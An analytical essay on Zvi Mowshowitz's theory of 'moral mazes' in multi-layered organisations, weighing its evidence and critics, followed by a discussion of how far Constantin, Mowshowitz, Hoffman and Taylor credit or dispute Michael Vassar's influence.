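Mowshowitz thinks direct contact with the work, or responsibility for the whole organisation, keeps people honest. In a firm with three levels, every conversation between a boss and a subordinate includes either the head of the firm or a front-line worker. At four levels, some middle managers report to other middle managers, though each still deals with the top or the bottom. At five levels, some middle managers deal directly with neither, and at six, some of these managers report to others in the same position.

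As an illustration, suppose that every manager has five direct reports:

| Levels | People in the firm | People with managers both above and below them | Managers in direct contact with neither the head nor front-line staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 156 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 781 | 30 | 25 |
| 6 | 3,906 | 155 | 150 |

The three-level firm has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 people, and its five middle managers all supervise front-line staff. The five-level firm has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 people, and the 30 people on its second and third levels have managers both above and below them.

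Thirty people are about 4 per cent of that firm, and the share barely changes when the firm adds a sixth level. They matter because of their position in the hierarchy. News from the front line passes through one middle manager to reach the head of the three-level firm, and through three to reach the head of the five-level firm. If each manager passed on 80 per cent of the bad news, the head of the three-level firm would hear 80 per cent of it, and the head of the five-level firm about half. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and managers who share a motive to hide the same problem would not filter it independently.

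Mowshowitz at first overstated the number of layers in the companies Jackall studied. He had treated pay grades as levels of management, but someone can move up a grade and keep the same boss and staff. A reader calculated that twenty real levels would require more than a million people, even if each manager had just two reports. Mowshowitz corrected the claim and said his main point was the difference between organisations with one to three levels and those with five or more.

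His evidence for the effect of layers is mostly personal. He says several of his employers added them and became more maze-like and less productive each time, even when he was running the company himself. Those firms were presumably also growing and changing in other ways, so his experience can't show how much of the decline was due to the layers.

### How to recognise a maze, and what to do about it

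Mowshowitz offers seven questions for judging an organisation. The first two do most of the work:

1. How many levels of hierarchy does it have?
2. Do people have "skin in the game", meaning that they personally gain or lose by the results?
3. Do they have "soul in the game", meaning that they care about the results for reasons other than money or blame?
4. How do people describe their jobs?
5. Does the organisation recognise differences in skill and reward excellence?
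6. Is there any slack?
7. What do you notice if you simply pay attention to how people act?

Mowshowitz was wary of any organisation with four levels of hierarchy, and he would assume that one with many more was a maze until he saw evidence otherwise. He also claimed that people are safe if those they work for have soul in the game, because a maze would have driven such bosses out. A reader replied that friends at large nonprofits had passionate colleagues but also plenty of office politics and gaming of metrics. Mowshowitz agreed that he had probably put it too strongly. He added that the people who run mazes are happy to have passionate front-line staff, who work harder for less pay, so it is the bosses' attitude that matters.

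Economic theory gives some support to Mowshowitz's interest in motives, though it isn't about mazes. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider a company that wants both profit and social impact but can measure one better than the other. They show that it may do best to appoint a manager biased towards the goal it measures less well. A boss who cares about the work itself could similarly protect things that bonuses don't reward. The model does not show that such a person would survive the promotion process Mowshowitz describes.

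Mowshowitz's main advice to individuals is to identify mazes before joining or doing business with them, and to work elsewhere. He recommends starting an ordinary small business that pays its costs from sales. He thinks it is often worth splitting up an organisation to keep managers' performance visible, even when the split makes no sense otherwise. Reforming an existing maze usually takes a bold leader who replaces many of the staff. One reader described a company whose new chief executive had cut the number of levels from about ten to eight. Finding the right person to speak to had become easier, but employees comfortable with the old culture still held the company back.

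His most ambitious remedy is a "full alternative stack", a separate set of institutions and funding that would let people do useful work without depending on mazes. He admits that this leaves two large problems. The founders would need a way to tell who was likely to bring the old behaviour with them, and anyone known to have money attracts people who will put on an act to get it. Two years later, he wrote that he and others had pursued almost none of the steps he had proposed.

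### How well the argument holds up

Jackall's fieldwork is good evidence that some managers thought loyalty and appearance mattered more to their careers than results. Because he interviewed senior people, this is hard to dismiss as the complaint of those who failed. But he studied only a few companies, about four decades ago, so his book cannot show how common such organisations are or whether extra layers of management cause this behaviour.

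Many of Mowshowitz's readers said that their own large employers were nothing like this. In the *Roundup*, he gave three reasons for giving these reports little weight. People who read long essays about clear thinking probably avoid the worst workplaces, people are more likely to comment when they disagree, and those inside a maze tend not to notice it. The first two are ordinary problems with a self-selected sample, so nobody can tell from the comments how common mazes are. The third would let him discount almost any favourable report from an insider. He supported it by saying his view of several former employers became much worse in the months after he left, but people can also misremember a job they were glad to leave.

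A more specific objection is that large firms vary internally. One reader who knew several of them had seen some departments that sounded horrible and others that worked reasonably well, and suspected that good engineers moved to the better ones. Departments in the same company can have the same number of management layers above them, so layers cannot explain all of the difference. Local leadership and how easily a team can measure its work presumably matter too. Mowshowitz's rule about counting levels doesn't allow for these differences, though his questions about skill and personal stakes do.

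Raymond Arnold's *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023) defends a narrower version of the theory. Arnold, who posts as Raemon, argues that an organisation becomes more deceptive, more political and less connected to its original goals as it adds layers of middle management. He deliberately leaves out other parts of Mowshowitz's model, so his claim is easier to test and does not depend on managers being hostile to morality. One commenter accepted the concern but thought a chief executive would do harm by putting off hiring managers the organisation needed. The commenter would rather find ways for the chief executive to stay informed and for managers to settle disputes with evidence.

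Startups are a difficult test for either version. In *How Real Moral Mazes (in Bay Area startups)?* (2022), Gordon Seidoh Worley compared the theory with startups, and a reader replied that he was looking in the wrong place because mazes develop in large bureaucracies. That fits the argument about layers. But Mowshowitz also thinks that investors can act as an extra level of management, and that startups often perform doing business for the investors who are effectively their bosses. Hoffman had similarly described startup metrics as theatrical props. If investors count as a level only in some cases, critics need to know which cases before they can use a small company as evidence against Mowshowitz.

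Another reader argued that mazes cannot survive competition, and that firms like Google could sustain internal politics because patents and copyright protected them. Restaurants face intense competition and rarely become mazes. Mowshowitz replied that his theory was about competition between managers for promotion, and that he had never proposed reducing competition between firms. To explain why honest competitors do not replace the mazes, he says that mazes are at a disadvantage when they deal with healthy organisations, but that this disadvantage shrinks as more of their customers, partners and regulators become mazes too. *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* questions whether mazes are becoming more common, and Mowshowitz has no measurements over time that could settle this.

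In the *Roundup*, Mowshowitz says that self-interest is "far from the whole picture". The most speculative part of his theory is that some people instinctively and unselfishly oppose everything of value. He calls them Moloch's Army, after the god whose name rationalists use for competition that destroys what people care about, and thinks they recognise and promote one another. This is close to Hoffman's idea of depravity. Mowshowitz had not found a way to explain his idea without sounding crazy. Ordinary incentives already account for most of the behaviour he describes.

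Klement's *In praise of the (good) middle manager* reports a study of the video game industry by Ethan Mollick. Differences between middle managers explained about 22 per cent of the variation in games' success, against about 8 per cent for the designers and engineers. This supports Mowshowitz's view that managers differ greatly in ability, contrary to what Jackall's interviewees believed. But it counts against Mowshowitz's suggestion that a handful of people in a large company may produce all the value while the rest play politics. The games industry may be unusually favourable to good managers, since each game has its own sales figures.

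In a survey of 320,000 employees described in the World Economic Forum's *Are middle managers the key to organisational change?* (2015), the most miserable tended to be mid-level managers with five to ten years at the company and good but unexceptional ratings. That fits Mowshowitz's picture of people who work hard for promotions they mostly do not get, though the survey was not about honesty. To test Arnold's claim directly, researchers would need to compare what managers report with what is happening, before and after their firm adds a layer of management.

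## How far do the four credit or dispute Vassar's influence?

Constantin and Mowshowitz have credited Vassar by name and said roughly what for. Taylor describes him as a collaborator and shares at least one of his main beliefs, but disputes other people's claims about how much he changed her. Hoffman does not seem to have published an account of Vassar's influence on him, though he has commented on how other people react to Vassar.

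### What Constantin says she learned

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on cryptography, asked on LessWrong which of Vassar's ideas had led people to recommend him. Constantin replied with eleven examples of "valuable true things I've learned from Michael".

Several were about courage and work. One was that most people, especially affluent ones, are far too afraid of social disapproval, so someone can succeed where others fail just by being braver. Another was that nobody needs to live up to a childhood idea of a good upper-middle-class person to make money or intellectual progress. A third was that most real productivity comes from "fiddly puttering" with something fascinating, such as a piece of hardware, a spreadsheet of costs or a poem.

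Other ideas were about society: science was more efficient from the late nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, many promising medical innovations never reach wide use, and good projects go undone because people assume they are scams. A company like MetaMed makes sense only if medicine overlooks useful discoveries, and its trouble finding buyers could easily have suggested the idea about scams.

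Constantin also credited Vassar with the idea that evolutionary game theory explains much of human behaviour, including how people act in coalitions. Another idea she credited to him was that evil exists, in the sense that some strategies spread rapidly, wipe out other strategies and then wipe themselves out, so not every conflict is a misunderstanding. This is close to the conflict theory that Vassar defended to Greenberg two years later.

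Wei Dai found much of the list plausible but wanted more detail. He asked whether people value their social position too much, or take too few risks even by their own standards. He suggested that science may have slowed because the easy discoveries are gone and the harder ones require larger groups to coordinate, which takes a lot of effort. He had once spent a lot of time making encryption code a few per cent faster, and considered this less productive than his work on philosophy and AI safety.

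He also asked whether Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, was an example of evil in this sense. Another participant thought it wasn't if the people responsible were simply enriching themselves. The participant instead gave the example of someone who is enjoying lunch with a friend as an equal and feels an urge to put the friend down, even though doing so would spoil the conversation and gain nothing.

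One reader suggested that these lessons were partly specific to Constantin and might look obvious or irrelevant to anyone else. None of the eleven concerns effective altruism, OpenAI or AI timelines. Her argument that exaggeration in EA could grow like a financial bubble resembles the point about strategies that spread and then destroy themselves. But she did not say it came from Vassar, and bubbles are familiar enough that she could have thought of it without him.

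### Mowshowitz's acknowledgement

At the end of the *Mazes Sequence Roundup*, Mowshowitz credits Hoffman, Constantin and Vassar with "the impetus to read Moral Mazes and take it seriously", adding that it takes a lot of motivation to get through such a heavy book. Hoffman, Vassar, Taylor and several others also helped him edit the series. He says it would probably not exist, or would have been much weaker, without strong editorial feedback.

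He credits the main editors separately, saying Hoffman was vital early on in helping him understand the problem and Vassar later made sure he "didn't miss the important points". Vassar therefore had a real part in the series, but so did others, and Hoffman gets more credit for the early thinking. The acknowledgement is also good evidence that Vassar and all four writers contributed to the same work.

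A LessWrong user who met Vassar several times in Berlin reported hearing the ideas in the series from him. That does not show they began with him, since he could have been passing on what he had learned from Jackall's book or Mowshowitz's drafts. Mowshowitz could also draw on his experience with his former employers.

Mowshowitz's theory most closely matches the ideas Constantin credits to Vassar in its description of Moloch's Army, the supposed group of people who instinctively oppose everything of value. Mowshowitz says people with this mindset do not calculate what they would prefer or might accomplish, which is also true of the person who insults a friend at lunch. He does not say where he got the idea.

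### Hoffman's comments on Vassar

In the LessWrong discussion of Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, some people described Vassar as dangerously persuasive. Hoffman replied that to the people he knew who had not grown up expecting to go to college, Vassar was "obviously just a guy with an interesting perspective". He thought they had more experience of concrete dangers, which conformity could not protect them from, and so were less sensitive to having their assumptions challenged. As far as he knew, he had not met anyone with that background before 2020.

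Hoffman's criticism of GiveWell obviously draws on his own job there. When people in the same discussion asked about Vassar's case against EA, one participant told them to ask Hoffman for the details about GiveWell. If Vassar's case relied on Hoffman's experience, Hoffman also influenced Vassar.

According to another, fuller summary in that discussion, EA organisations do not do what they say they do, and their cost-effectiveness estimates are badly biased. The summary also includes the claims that utilitarianism is not enough without principles and that the effects of giving to distant places are hard to predict. Its conclusion is that donors should usually help people they know more about, and prefer kinds of help that build people's abilities and knowledge. According to one participant, Vassar acted on this during the COVID-19 pandemic by working to get protective equipment to prisoners.

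Hoffman had been arguing for the first of these points in print since 2017. A reader could accept everything he wrote about GiveWell's numbers without accepting the objection to utilitarianism.

### Taylor and the dispute of 2021

Taylor recalled in her 2021 essay that Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, had complained that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known thinker. Taylor thought Salamon was worried that the community would no longer agree on who its leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was prompting people to lower their opinions of others but not to raise them. In both accounts, Salamon thought Vassar could change how people at MIRI judged their leaders.

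Scott Alexander made a much larger claim in a comment on Taylor's essay. He described a group around Vassar who saw ordinary society as "infinitely corrupt" and thought people had to "jailbreak" themselves from it. In his account, Vassar thought MIRI and CFAR were no worse than other places, but resented that they had wasted a chance to be better. Alexander also blamed Vassar's circle for serious psychological harm to several people. He said he lacked hard evidence for all his points, and Taylor and Davis both disputed his account. Many readers found him persuasive. Taylor's essay had a score above 200 before he commented. Two months later it had 61, and his comment had 382.

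Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards*, published in December 2021. She called Alexander's description hyperbolic, since infinite corruption would leave nothing to steal. But she confirmed that she and Vassar both believed professionals and managers regularly work in corrupt and damaging environments. In her first essay she had mentioned other grounds for this belief, including Jackall's book and conversations with people who had worked in corporate management.

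Taylor denied that Vassar had made her suspicious of MIRI and CFAR. She had already sensed that people around her were acting in ways that harmed her or the organisation's mission, and was relieved to talk about it with Vassar and others. She also thought MIRI's leaders had encouraged a kind of conflict theory, in which many AI organisations were trying to destroy the world within twenty years and could not be reasoned with about alignment.

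Taylor knows best what she thought before she knew Vassar well. Her account still leaves him a substantial role, because he could have given her a theory that explained a vague suspicion she already had. Similarly, Davis had talked with Vassar many times about how MIRI, CFAR and the wider community had failed to live up to their stated purposes, but said he held this view independently.

The word "jailbreak" is associated with Vassar but seems to have come largely from other people. Alexander took it from a third person's account and said he did not know whether Vassar used it. Davis searched his emails for the word and found no uses by Vassar. Taylor wrote that Vassar did not often use it.

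The discussion then turned to how much influence one person can have. One commenter, apparently Taylor, compared the claims about Vassar with beliefs at Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation, where members had worried about planting harmful ideas in one another's minds. The commenter said that some people were congratulating rationalists on being more sensible than that while crediting Vassar with a similar power. Alexander agreed that this was awkward. He thought people should generally be trusted to reason for themselves, but that the concept of a cult implies exceptions. He admitted to being "somewhat inconsistent", and preferred that to settling the question too early.

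Another participant argued that Alexander was not being inconsistent, since people's influence may vary so much that it is reasonable to worry about one person in ten thousand. The reply was that something must explain such a difference, and that people should discuss what it is.

Participants offered several ordinary explanations for Vassar's influence. One was that he had helped set up the community by leading SIAI and running its Singularity Summits, and so was unusually good at changing the ideas that circulated in it. Another was that many rationalists see their work on EA or AI alignment as what makes them good people, so a persuasive argument against that work also threatens their view of themselves.

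Davis suspected a selection effect, since Vassar looked for people likely to understand him. Someone replied that ideas normally spread this way, because anyone making an argument starts with people who already accept some of its premises. The four writers may also have sought Vassar's company partly because they already thought somewhat as he did, in which case their agreement with him is weak evidence of what he taught them.

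Taylor later corrected one part of her answer. Alexander had clarified a remark about how MIRI should have responded to some of the things she was saying, so she noted that her criticism of it was questionable. The correction did not change what either had said about Vassar's influence.

### Salamon's changing advice

The exchange that produced Constantin's list began in February 2019, when Salamon commented on an essay in which Alexander argued that a thinker with a few brilliant ideas can be worth hearing despite many bad ones. Salamon had often used that argument to defend Vassar when people complained that his reasoning was obviously fallacious, and she now regretted it. She wrote that communities need to know whose claims they can build on, and that even someone who only wants new ideas can be misled for a long time. Alexander mostly agreed. He had been thinking of books, and thought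 charisma was more powerful in person.

In November 2020, shortly after another site cited her comment as a reason to avoid Vassar, Salamon wrote that she would no longer post such a comment. She still had reservations about how his conversations affected people, but she did not advise everyone to stay away, because she thought he was trying to help himself and others towards the truth. A friend who had known him for a long time had influenced her. Soon after a conversation with Vassar, the friend often doubted what he had said, but in the long run she usually agreed with what she had thought while talking to him.

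Salamon went further in 2021 and apologised for her part in Vassar's exclusion from the community, which she called unjust and harmful. Vassar had been intensely criticising her and many others. She disliked this and was sure it had unconsciously helped lead to her 2019 comment. She thought she should have disclosed it like a conflict of interest.

Her reversals make other people's silence about Vassar harder to interpret. For some years, writers who publicly credited him risked being associated with someone the community was excluding, so a missing acknowledgement from that period is only weak evidence that he had no influence.

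### Why spoken influence is hard to trace

Many of the writers have discussed their ideas with Vassar. One LessWrong user who knew his thinking well said he stood out more for breadth than depth, and was unsure which of his ideas were original. Another had no clear sense that the ideas were especially good or bad, but thought Vassar's brainstorming mattered because it could help people take more initiative or see the world in a new way. That kind of influence might affect everything a person writes without giving them a specific idea to credit to him.

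The public record is also incomplete. Taylor reported that concerns about public relations kept much of the discussion about possible corruption in EA and rationalist institutions offline.

One reader had listened to two or three interviews with Vassar and about three older talks, and still had "no clue what the central claims are". They understood Mowshowitz and Constantin best, Taylor less well, and Hoffman and Vassar least. They knew of nobody who had come to agree with Vassar, or even to understand his views, from his writing and interviews alone, and said this almost always seemed to happen in person.

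Another reader partly disagreed. During a long period without contact with Vassar, Hoffman or Taylor, this person had come to accept some of their views by reading them and thinking along similar lines semi-independently. But the reader had talked with all three earlier, and had learned from Vassar himself only in person or through people who had talked to him. A third reader had picked up things from Vassar's Twitter posts but had not distinguished his ideas from Hoffman's and Taylor's.

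People can also reach the same idea independently. Two years before Hoffman's essay on shame appeared, one of its eventual readers had noticed that shame can make people forget their own actions and motives. If Hoffman had published first and the reader had then described the experience in similar words, the reader would have seemed to be borrowing from Hoffman.

### Where they differ on AI risk

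The four hold different positions on AI. When Hoffman argued against OpenAI, he assumed, as Vassar did in his warnings, that a powerful system with the wrong goals could be disastrous. Taylor rejected MIRI's view that AGI was probably near. According to her essay, someone in the community told her that to disagree with MIRI on this, she must believe she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how people reason. She was also discouraged from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion would bring it sooner. She later published work on forecasting anyway.

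Mowshowitz was still drawing attention to concerns about OpenAI in 2025. Constantin took no position on AI risk in her list of lessons from Vassar. Taylor made her statements in 2021 or earlier, before most of the advances relevant to her forecast, so they are weak evidence of how much she and Mowshowitz would disagree in 2026.
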